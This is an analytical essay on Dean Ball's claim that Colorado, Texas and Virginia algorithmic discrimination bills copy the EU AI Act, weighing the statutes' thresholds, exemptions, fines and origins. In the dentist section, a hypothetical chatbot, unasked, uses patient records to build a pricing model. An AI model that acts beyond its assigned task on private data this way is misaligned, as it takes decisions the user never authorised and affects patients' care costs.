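# Dean Ball's argument that US state algorithmic discrimination bills import European AI regulation

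## The state bills and the European law, up to May 2024

Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful different treatment of a legally protected group, or an unlawful effect on it, resulting from the use of an AI system. Lawmakers in several US states proposed bills against it in 2024 and 2025. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that these bills would bring the compliance system of the European Union's AI Act to America and burden ordinary businesses that use AI as well as the firms that build it. He drew the argument together in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in February 2025.

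Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, according to Scalia Law School's *Dean Ball* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave that month. He knew state government from an earlier job, listed in the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball*, as senior program manager of the Hoover Institution's State and Local Governance Initiative. He later advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball* (2026).

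The European law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, including social scoring, and imposes duties on a list of high-risk uses, which Ball says includes uses in financial services, education, employment, utilities, government services and law enforcement. The law divides these duties between "providers", the firms that develop AI systems, and "deployers", the firms or public bodies that use them. Providers must manage the system's risks and give deployers the information they need to meet their own obligations. Deployers, on Ball's reading, must write a risk management plan and carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs.

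### Discrimination without intent

The worry behind the American bills, that algorithms can discriminate, is older than ChatGPT. In 2015 Amazon found that a résumé-screening tool it had built but never used marked down women's résumés. Ball describes a hospital algorithm that learned from past spending on patients. Hospitals had spent less on black patients, so the algorithm recommended less care for them. Either result could arise without anyone intending it, which makes such cases awkward for any law that depends on motive.

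Under a theory in American law called disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a warehouse, and the employer's software favours applicants with no gaps in their work history. The software doesn't use applicants' sex, but it passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women, because more of the women have taken time out to raise children. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. By the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in civil rights law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

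It is only a warning sign. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains the next steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination. Once the women have shown the disparity, the employer must show that the preference for unbroken work histories is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refused a less discriminatory method that would have served its needs as well.

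Disparate impact theory suits AI because anyone can count a system's results, while its "intent" may be impossible to find. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court left unclear whether disparate impact law is itself constitutional. A city had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared their racial disparities would expose it to a disparate impact claim. The Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued.

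### New York City's narrower model

New York City tried a narrower law first. Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, explains that an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor calculates the kind of ratio in the warehouse example, by sex, race and ethnicity. The city's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

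The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Advocates thought employers could avoid this too easily. If a recruiter glances at each recommendation before approving it, the employer can argue that a person made the decision and that the law does not cover the tool.

Early compliance figures gave them some support. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no covered tool has nothing to post, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. That is itself a serious defect, since outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found 44 public audit reports as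 of November 2024. Weak enforcement may also explain part of the shortfall. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

State lawmakers who wanted a broader law therefore had to decide how much an AI output must matter before any duties apply. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) describes three thresholds. The lowest covers any system that facilitates a decision, the middle one covers a system that is a "substantial factor", and the highest covers only a system that is the "controlling factor". Rice, Francis and Lamont all worked at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that helped to convene a working group of state lawmakers on AI. Industry representatives told lawmakers that a low threshold would cover calculators and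 Excel. Civil rights groups replied that a high one would let firms avoid the duties by having a human rubber-stamp the output. Colorado adopted the middle threshold, which first appeared in a Connecticut bill in 2024 and satisfied neither side.

### The Colorado AI Act as signed

Colorado's bill passed the state House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024. Its duties were to begin on 1 February 2026 but never took effect, because the legislature repealed and replaced the law in May 2026.

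The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk when it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. A consequential decision materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets something, or its cost or terms, in any of eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A substantial factor is an AI output that assists in making the decision and could alter its outcome. This expressly includes any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that someone uses as a basis for the decision. So a recruiter who reads a score and then makes up her own mind is still using a high-risk system, provided the score could have changed the result. Advocates saw the lack of such coverage as a gap in New York's law.

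The Act's definition of high-risk systems leaves out those meant for a narrow procedural task and those meant to detect patterns in past decisions without displacing human judgement. It also lists everyday technologies that are excluded unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. These include spreadsheets, databases, calculators and spell-checkers, along with chatbots whose terms of use forbid discriminatory content. Since a system has to be a substantial factor in such a decision to count as high-risk at all, the list excludes nothing that the definition would otherwise cover.

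The Act's central duty requires both developers and deployers to use reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For developers, the duty covers only risks from the system's intended and contracted uses. A firm that carries out the Act's more specific duties and follows any rules the attorney general adds gains a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, so the attorney general would have to prove that it did not.

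Developers must make most of their disclosures to deployers, their customers. They must tell deployers what the system is for, which uses are harmful or inappropriate, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its limitations are, how they tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it. They must also give deployers what they need for their impact assessments, and publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they manage the risks. A developer that learns its system has probably caused discrimination has 90 days to inform the attorney general and all known deployers. Developers do not have to disclose trade secrets.

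Deployers have more duties. They must run a risk management programme that is reasonable given their size and a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system when they deploy it, every year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment records the system's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, its input data and outputs, its performance measures, and how it is monitored after deployment. Deployers must keep these records for three years after they stop using the system. One assessment may cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law is acceptable if it is reasonably similar.

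Deployers also have duties to the people affected by their decisions. Before a decision, a deployer must tell the person that it is using a high-risk system and describe the system in plain language. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must give the principal reasons, including how far the AI contributed and where the data came from. It must also let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovers algorithmic discrimination must report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

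A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees escapes three of these duties: the risk management programme, the impact assessment, and a public website statement about its systems. To qualify, it has to meet several conditions for as long as it uses the system:

- It does not train the system on its own data, and any further learning by the system draws on data from elsewhere.
- It uses the system only for purposes that the developer has disclosed.
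- It passes on to consumers any impact assessment of similar content that the developer has supplied.

Firms under comparable regulation get broader relief. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, and so do banks whose regulators examine them under equivalent standards for high-risk AI. Systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, are exempt. Anyone who relies on an exemption must prove that it applies.

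Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so individuals cannot sue under it, though they keep any claims they have under other laws. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under state consumer protection law. A firm has a defence if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise follows a recognised risk framework.

Before Polis signed the Colorado bill, lawyers at Faegre Drinker noted in *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* that it shared a "risk-based approach" with the European law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, named a different source. He told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". The company was Workday, whose officials said that they had engaged with lawmakers in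 Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. But the Colorado sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with the Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills, as The Sum & Substance reported in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Connecticut's bill failed after its governor threatened a veto, and Colorado went ahead alone.

### Polis's reservations

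Polis told lawmakers in a letter that he had signed the bill "with reservations". He wrote that the law creates a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, with "narrow exceptions for small deployers". Pluribus News quoted this passage in *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation and competition, preferred a federal approach, and urged the legislature to improve the law before it took effect.

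Ball also objected to the Colorado law's legal theory. In a passage quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulates the results of AI use "regardless of intent". This overstates how far existing law depends on intent. Title VII has long covered unintended effects in employment, and the Colorado definition covers only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, which seems to leave the employer's business-necessity defence in place. Rice and colleagues, however, call the interaction between such provisions and existing civil rights law unclear. The requirement that a firm look for discrimination and document the search before anyone has complained is more clearly new.

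The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, warned that people could appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse". The statute does allow appeals without any sign of discrimination. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver firm Thumper.ai, feared liability if a bank or employer misused a general-purpose tool that his company had supplied. The statute protects developers more than he supposed, because their duty of care covers only intended and contracted uses.

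Supporters wanted stricter rules. The attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails. A coalition of labour, consumer and civil rights groups later urged lawmakers, in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), to keep the broad definition of covered systems because it made the law harder to evade. Scherer thought the small-business exemption, which Polis had called narrow, was "way too broad".

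Both descriptions fit, depending on which duties one counts. A letting agency with ten employees that buys a tenant-screening tool off the shelf does not need a risk management programme or an impact assessment, the most expensive documents the Act requires, if it meets the conditions for the exemption. It must still notify every applicant, explain every rejection to which the tool contributed, hear appeals, and take reasonable care against discrimination. If it trains the tool on its own records of past tenants, it loses the exemption and must also produce those documents.

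## Ball's case that the burden would fall on ordinary businesses, August 2024 to January 2025

Ball made his case in four essays, mainly against algorithmic impact assessments. He called them "trojan horses" that let government intrude on private business. He later dated the remark to June 2024, but it most likely comes from Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, subtitled "The AI Policy Trojan Horse", which more likely appeared in August. Hyperdimensional's *Sitemap* (2024) places the essay after a post on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in late July.

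Ball thinks it perfectly reasonable to ask whether a bank's model was trained on past loan decisions that discriminated against minorities. He also accepts that language models show racial bias, and mentions findings that they label speakers of African American Vernacular English "unintelligent" or "criminals". But he disputes the remedy of impact assessments, which date from the mid-2010s, when an AI system did one repeatable task. A business can use a language model for customer enquiries, proposals and invoices. Under some of the bills, it might have to write a separate assessment for each use, despite having no idea how to measure bias.

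He also asks what the algorithm is being compared with. If a lender's model approves fewer applicants from one group, it matters whether the human loan officers did better or worse. A model that halves their disparity is an improvement, but an assessment of the model alone will show only the remaining disparity. Neither Colorado's list of what an assessment must contain nor the later Texas list includes this comparison. Ball gives the point little attention in his later essays, though it is one of his better arguments.

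### The dentist and the chatbot

Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* sets out the full contrast between the two kinds of system. Ball published it two posts before Hyperdimensional's *One Down, Many To Go* (19 December 2024), which places it in the first half of that month. He writes that a bank adopting a loan model is already spending a lot of money and time, so a little extra bureaucracy can't do much harm, and that the bank also knows what the model is for.

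Ball imagines the owner of a small dental practice trying a new chatbot on invoices and routine paperwork. It completes the sample forms within seconds and writes scripts to automate the rest. Then, unasked, it uses the practice's patient records to build a model of each patient's future dental needs and a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 per cent, all in less than a minute. Ball asks whether this work, if the dentist adopted it, could materially affect the cost or terms of care for a protected group, which is roughly how Colorado defines a consequential decision. It probably could, so the dentist would need an impact assessment and a risk management plan. Ball calls this a Catch-22 because the assessment must state the system's purpose and intended uses, which the dentist can't know without trying the system in the practice, and the dentist can't try it there without an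 assessment.

The Colorado AI Act, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), would cover the pricing model in that minute's work but not the paperwork, so Ball is right only about the pricing model. The model would be a high-risk system because it would change what patients pay. Colorado's exemption for small deployers would normally spare the practice the assessment and the risk plan, but not if it trains the system on its own data, as it would by fitting prices to its patient records. Filling in forms and invoicing at prices the dentist has already set involve no decision about anyone's care, and the Act excludes narrow procedural tasks in any case.

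This complicates his distinction. A pricing model built from one practice's records has a single, known purpose, and the records may reflect old patterns in who could afford treatment. It is a small version of the bank's loan model, for which Ball concedes an assessment may be sensible. But the chatbot has made such a model cheaper to build. An assessment added little to the cost of the bank's expensive project, while it could easily be the most expensive part of the dentist's, which took 45 seconds. Ball doesn't put it this way, but this is the better argument in his example.

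Colorado's Act partly avoids this Catch-22 by permitting testing before deployment, as long as it is not under real-world conditions. The dentist could run the pricing model on last year's patients to see what prices it would have set, but could not try it on next week's. The assessment also need only cover what the deployer reasonably knows or can find out. One reader commented on Ball's essay that, whatever the law required, it would be irresponsible to change a business so much without understanding the system.

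Ball also writes here of "your report to the government", which is misleading. He was more accurate about the Texas draft in Hyperdimensional that October, when he said that deployers would write the reports mostly to themselves and keep them in a drawer. Colorado works the same way. The firm keeps the assessment, the attorney general can require the firm to hand it over within 90 days, and the state's open records law doesn't cover it. But as Ball pointed out in October, the state can use what a firm writes there against it, for example if the firm records a risk and does little about it.

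Ball expected the damage to larger firms to be mostly cultural. Managers would centralise decisions about AI, committees would slow those decisions down, and firms would monitor how their employees used AI. Firms would also stick to their written plans for too long. He cited Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, for the view that central plans hinder the spread of general-purpose technologies. These predictions are plausible, but they have not been tested in Colorado because its duties never took effect.

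### The Texas draft

Texas's draft bill was easier for Ball to criticize. State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, released the draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* on 28 October 2024. It combined duties like Colorado's with a list of banned uses and a new regulator. Pluribus News reported that Capriglione told stakeholders more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Lawmaker Files Comprehensive AI Bill With Red State Touch* (2024) described the draft's reporting requirements as looser than Colorado's. But they were stricter on timing, because deployers had to complete assessments twice a year instead of once and report discrimination within ten days instead of 90. The draft did exempt every business that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, which includes most dental practices.

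Ball's most damaging objection was to the draft's ban on any AI system that "infers, or is capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent, whatever the system's purpose. As he wrote in Hyperdimensional, every current language model can do this, since recognising the mood of a passage is a basic skill for such models. A similar clause covered systems capable of inferring race, sex, religion or political opinions from biometric identifiers. If a user's recorded voice counts as such an identifier, this clause would have banned any voice assistant that could tell a man from a woman. The text supports Ball on both clauses. As worded, the draft would have banned ChatGPT, though Capriglione presumably did not intend that.

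Ball also objected to the Texas AI Council, which could adopt "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". He read this as power over almost every use of AI by any company with ties to Texas. The same clause limited the council to rules "necessary to administer its duties", which were mostly to advise state agencies. But the council also had to ensure that AI development in the state was safe, ethical and in the public interest, a duty broad enough to make his reading fair.

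The third objection was to the exemption for open-source developers. To qualify, a developer had to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system for consequential decisions without substantially modifying it. Anyone can download an open language model and ask it to rank job applicants without modifying it, so it is hard to see what steps would have been enough.

### What House Bill 1709 changed

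Capriglione filed a revised version of the Texas bill just before Christmas. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, predicted another "furious battle" like the one over SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models that the governor had vetoed in September. Ball thought the Texas bill went further. He wrote in Hyperdimensional in January 2025 that SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop, while the Texas bill covered AI of any size or cost.

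Capriglione's new text, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or House Bill 1709, met several of Ball's complaints. It dropped the ban on inferring emotions, limited the biometric clause to systems built specifically to infer sensitive attributes, and made assessments annual. It also removed the private right of action, which had been narrower than Ball's October essay implied. Individuals could have sued only over the banned uses, and could have won court orders and legal costs but no damages. The council kept its power to set ethical standards, and the open-source exemption kept its impossible condition. One "capable of" clause also survived, banning any system capable of producing unlawful sexual images. Read literally, it covers many general image generators.

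The biggest change was to the test for whether an AI output matters enough to a decision. Ball wrote, correctly, that the draft had left "substantial factor" undefined, but the draft's test relied on "contributing factor", which it defined very loosely as any factor that someone intended to consider, alone or with other criteria. House Bill 1709 replaced this with a substantial factor test. The decision-maker must consider the factor, it must be likely to alter the outcome, and it must outweigh every other factor. Ball welcomed the change but thought the bill "still far too expansive", and used a hiring round as an example to show why.

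### Seven uses of AI in one hiring round

Ball imagines an employer, too big to count as a small business, that uses seven AI tools, each from a different developer, to fill one job. He says all seven would be substantial factors in consequential decisions, and each would probably need its own assessment. The bill's test gives a different result from Ball's if the decision is whom to hire and on what terms.

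| Use of AI | Does it pass the three-part test? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the job description | No | Nobody weighs the description when choosing between applicants |
| Targeting job advertisements | Arguable | The algorithm alone decides who sees the advertisement, but the platform runs it, not the employer |
| Blocking bots and malicious applicants | Arguable | A real applicant whom the tool blocks by mistake has lost the job on its word alone; a tool that only flags suspects has less weight |
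| Filtering applications | Yes | The employer never looks at the people whom the tool removes |
| Scheduling interviews | No | The employer has already chosen whom to meet |
| Extracting facts from résumés | Usually no | The recruiter, or the filtering tool, weighs the facts |
| Setting the salary | Yes, if the employer follows the figure | Pay is one of the terms of employment |

That makes two clear cases and two doubtful ones. Ball counts seven by treating each step as a separate decision. On that reading, the third part of the test excludes almost nothing, because software that handles a step alone is bound to be the weightiest factor in it. The reading has some basis in the bill, which covers "any decision" with a material effect on access to an employment opportunity and requires courts to construe the whole chapter broadly. A cautious company lawyer might well advise a client to assess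 all seven. But each step must still have a material effect on someone's access to the job, and it is hard to find one in the choice between a Tuesday and a Wednesday interview.

An employer that accepted Ball's count might still need fewer than seven documents, since one assessment could cover a comparable set of systems. A résumé parser and a filter might be comparable, but an advertising algorithm and a salary tool probably wouldn't be.

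Under House Bill 1709, a consequential decision must affect a "consumer", a term that excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". If a job applicant is acting in an employment context, the bill covers none of the example's seven uses. A court might reject that interpretation because it would leave the bill's mention of employment with very little effect, but an employer would surely have argued for it.

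### The fines

Ball estimated that this employer could face fines of $350,000 to $1,400,000. House Bill 1709 set the fine for most violations at $50,000 to $100,000, ten times the draft's range. His lower figure equals seven violations at the minimum fine. Seven at the maximum come to only $700,000, so his upper figure needs fourteen violations, or two for each tool. Ball mentions both failing to write the assessments and failing to follow them or the firm's risk management plan, which could account for two violations per tool. Seven "uncurable" violations, with a maximum fine of $200,000 each, could also reach $1,400,000, but a missing document is easy to cure.

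Before suing, the attorney general had to give the firm 30 days' notice, and could not sue if the firm fixed the violation in that time and documented the fix. Ball's employer has no assessments because it "did not know about the law". It would have learned of the law from the attorney general's letter, written the assessments within 30 days and paid no penalty. Ball leaves out this provision, which greatly weakens his example. If the firm ignored the letter, it would owe a total of $100,000 to $200,000 for one violation in each of the two clear cases, and twice that if the two doubtful cases also counted.

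In another respect, Ball's estimate may be too low. House Bill 1709 did not explain how to count violations, and Ball counts them by tool. Capriglione later suggested counting by person when he discussed House Bill 149, the reduced version that became law. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, he gave the example of an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied cover to 5,000 homeowners, and said the insurer could be liable for each denial. At House Bill 1709's minimum fine, 5,000 violations would come to $250 million. Capriglione added that firms would have time to fix their mistakes and that he did not mean to punish good-faith efforts.

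### Disparate impact and Ball's two repairs

House Bill 1709 also changed the definition of algorithmic discrimination from unlawful "differential treatment or impact" to "unlawful discrimination". Ball thought this would make little difference, since courts already accept disparate impact claims under existing law. In Hyperdimensional, he argued that such bills depend on disparate impact theory, because if only intentional discrimination counted, a firm would only have to state in its assessment that it did not intend to discriminate, and requiring the assessment would be pointless.

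Ball is right about the assessments, whose main use is to find unintended effects. He is less right about the rest of the bills, because they also include rights that don't depend on disparate impact theory. Someone denied a loan because the lender's software used another person's debts has good reason to want an explanation and a correction, even if no protected group is involved. Colorado's Act provided both, and House Bill 1709 provided a right to an explanation and an appeal.

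In the December essay, Ball proposed that lawmakers exempt all generative foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and define algorithmic discrimination by intent. The exemption would deal with the problem of unknown uses, but too broadly. An employer can filter résumés with a purpose-built tool or a general chatbot. If the exemption covered the employer's use as well as the model's developer, only filtering with the purpose-built tool would carry duties, and firms would have an obvious reason to switch to chatbots. Exempting only the developer would avoid this, and Colorado had partly moved towards this by limiting a developer's duty of care to intended and contracted uses.

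The second repair would narrow the bills far more. It would leave existing disparate impact suits alone, as Ball intended, but firms would no longer have to look for unintended effects in advance. Amazon's résumé tool and the hospital algorithm, the standard examples of the problem, would fall outside the new law.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ball doubted that the new law was needed. He argued that existing civil rights and consumer protection law can address harms after they occur. The harms he cited in February 2025 were eight known false arrests and the hospital algorithm. The arrests are poor evidence for or against Colorado's Act, which did not list policing among its eight areas. The hospital algorithm is more relevant, and it weakens his argument because people rarely sue over things they don't know about. A patient who missed out on extra care had no way of knowing that software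 had ranked other people higher, or why.

The bills' supporters made the same point in general terms, arguing that people cannot challenge an automated decision if they don't know it was automated. Colorado responded with rights that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024) summarised as notice before the decision and an explanation after an adverse one. Capriglione defended the Texas draft more broadly, as a way of "safeguarding fundamental rights" without giving up on innovation.

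Some consumer advocates thought the bills were too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology had already called Colorado's small-business exemption too broad, and critics like him had more to object to in House Bill 1709. It exempted small businesses from all its requirements, while Colorado had exempted them from three duties. It also kept the name "substantial factor" for its test but required the AI output to outweigh every other factor, which made the test close to the "controlling factor" threshold that civil rights groups had opposed.

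A lawsuit against Workday provides evidence for both sides. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, after applying without success for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its software. In July 2024 the judge allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley got that far without an AI statute, which supports Ball. But he had to infer that software had rejected him, partly from a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Colorado's Act would have required the employer to tell him. House Bill 1709 might not have, even if job applicants counted as consumers, because its notice duty covered only systems intended to interact with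 consumers, and a tool that filters applications in the background interacts only with the recruiter.

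## The claim of European origin and the replies, February 2025

In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the United States would not follow the European Union's lead in regulating AI. Ball answered in Hyperdimensional on 13 February that American states were already following the EU. He argued that their bills copied the AI Act's text and structure, that a coordinated group of lawmakers had spread them, and that the bills could add as much as 17 per cent to what firms spend on AI.

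Ball called this the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. It can happen through market pressure, when a global firm finds it cheapest to follow the European rules everywhere, or through imitation, when foreign lawmakers copy them. Ball's evidence is about imitation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so there was little market pressure.

Ball overstated how far states had gone in copying the EU's AI Act. He wrote that "more than a dozen US states are implementing laws" like it, but only Colorado had enacted one, and its requirements would not take effect for almost a year. His list included only ten other states, and two of those, California and Iowa, had no bill number yet.

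### The copied exemptions

Ball's best evidence is a set of exemptions. The European Commission's *Article 6*, from its online edition of the AI Act, describes four kinds of system that can fall outside the high-risk category even though their use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) has the same four in the same order.

| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Virginia House Bill 2094 |
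|---|---|
| "perform a narrow procedural task" | Same words |
| "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Same words |
| "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", but not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review | "detect any decision-making patterns or any deviations from pre-existing decision-making patterns", with no condition about human review |
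| Perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" for one of the Act's listed uses | Perform "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision" |

The resemblance is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Ball could have cited more evidence from the Virginia bill, which also followed the European definition of a general-purpose AI model, including the phrase "significant generality". As introduced in January, the bill had separate duties for "distributors", a category from the AI Act.

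But the clauses in the table are exemptions, so copying them made the Virginia bill less burdensome. Virginia's exemptions are also broader than the European ones. In Europe, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise fit an exemption, and a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register. The Virginia bill omits these conditions. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants before a recruiter reads their applications is high-risk in Europe because it profiles them. Under the Virginia bill, its developer could argue that ranking is only an exempt preparatory task.

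The Virginia bill also defined a substantial factor narrowly. The AI output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, which meant using it without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. The bill would not have covered a hiring tool if the recruiter thought seriously about each score. The European exemptions, by contrast, are for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* called the bill narrower than Colorado's Act and the European rules stricter. The bill was therefore poor evidence that lawmakers had copied the burden of the European rules, though it was a good example of their copying the text.

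### Who has to write an assessment

Ball also compared the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment with Virginia's impact assessment. Both address use, possible harm and human oversight, but the European assessment covers all fundamental rights, while Virginia's covers only algorithmic discrimination. Virginia's also requires three items that the European list lacks, namely the system's input data, any data the deployer used to customise it, and the metrics used to judge its performance. Ball replaced these three items with an ellipsis in his quotation.

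He also writes as if every deployer of a high-risk system in Europe had to do such an assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits the duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Commission's *Recital 96* includes education, health care, social services and housing among these public services. Most private employers are outside the duty. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the duties they do have, which include telling workers before they use a high-risk system in the workplace and telling people when they use one in decisions about them. Ball also says that European deployers must write a risk management plan, but the Act puts that duty on providers.

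A private warehouse company that screens applicants with AI would need no fundamental rights impact assessment in Europe. Under Colorado's Act, the same company would have needed an impact assessment every year if it had 50 or more employees. This supports Ball's argument that the bills would burden ordinary businesses, but counts against his claim that the burden came from Europe.

The state bills left out the parts of the AI Act that most resemble product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, a European provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also register the system. The state bills had no equivalent of the conformity assessment and relied instead on the firm's own paperwork.

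The states added liability for negligence. Ball points out that the EU had just backed away from its own attempt at AI liability, so in this respect the bills went further than Europe. He says almost all of the bills made developers liable. Virginia's bill originally put a duty of care only on deployers and distributors, but a state Senate committee draft dated the day before his essay included one for developers too.

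Ball also says that anyone could sue under the bills in Virginia and New Mexico, but he is wrong about Virginia. The bill as introduced stated that it created no private right of action, and the committee draft gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. This was still true of the final bill, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The maximum penalty was $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a wilful one, far below the Texas fines.

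### American ancestors

The central duty in the state bills, to assess automated decisions for discrimination, has a longer history in America than Ball's comparison suggests. Democrats in Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias, but it never passed. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) told the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that a similar New Jersey proposal went beyond federal policy, because it would make impact assessments mandatory for high-risk AI. The Commission's proposal that year did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the European Parliament added that requirement in 2023.

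By then California had AB 331, a bill introduced in January 2023 that also failed. It required developers and deployers to assess tools used in "consequential decisions" for "algorithmic discrimination". The bill already used the word "deployer", while the European draft still used "users" for such firms.

The risk management duties also have an American source. Virginia, like Colorado, pointed firms to the framework that NIST, a federal agency, published in 2023. Ball himself cites that framework and other Biden administration documents as evidence that algorithmic discrimination was already a priority in Washington.

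Ball has a partial answer, which is that the borrowing started earlier, with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation required "data protection impact assessments", American states passed their own privacy laws, and a profession developed to write the documents. On this account, Europe had already influenced the American proposals of 2019. That is plausible, but such influence is much less direct than copying the AI Act. Ball wrote that it was "a fact" that the bills imported "major parts of the AI Act". Lawmakers did import exemptions and definitions, but the main duty on deployers looks mostly American in origin.

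### The working group

Ball attributed the similar wording across states to the multistate working group that the Future of Privacy Forum convened. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the group's steering committee had introduced an algorithmic discrimination bill, and that the bills often used identical language. He added that the Forum's staff had written broadly supportive articles about the bills and that legislators had publicly thanked the Forum. He also pointed to the Forum's large presence in Europe, and concluded that its role was "in many ways" to export European technology regulation to American states. Nearly all the big technology companies fund the Forum, though Ball was careful not to claim that they supported the bills.

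"Nearly every" is too strong. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) named eleven committee members, ten of them legislators. Only five of the ten came from Colorado or a state on Ball's list: James Maroney of Connecticut, who chaired the committee, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. A sixth legislator, Kristen Gonzalez of New York, had a similar bill that Ball's list omits. Still, these six include the sponsors of the most prominent bills, and Maroney and Rodriguez had worked on identical bills the year before.

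Better evidence of coordination came from an open letter by lawmakers in the group from 32 states, which IAPP published in December 2024. They wrote that they had collaborated since 2022, were "working together on legislation for 2025", and planned to release draft model bills by early January for comment. They added that a model bill by some members did not necessarily have the others' endorsement. Of the five states on Ball's list with nobody on the steering committee, Illinois, New Mexico and Oklahoma had signatories, while Iowa and Nebraska did not.

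The lawmakers also gave their reasons in the letter, and none concerned Europe. They argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and cited a Pew survey in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. They expected Congress to do nothing, as it had on privacy, where they said the last major federal law dated from 1998. They agreed that state policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that important systems need human oversight. These reasons support notice and human review, but the lawmakers argued much less for the impact assessments that Ball disliked most.

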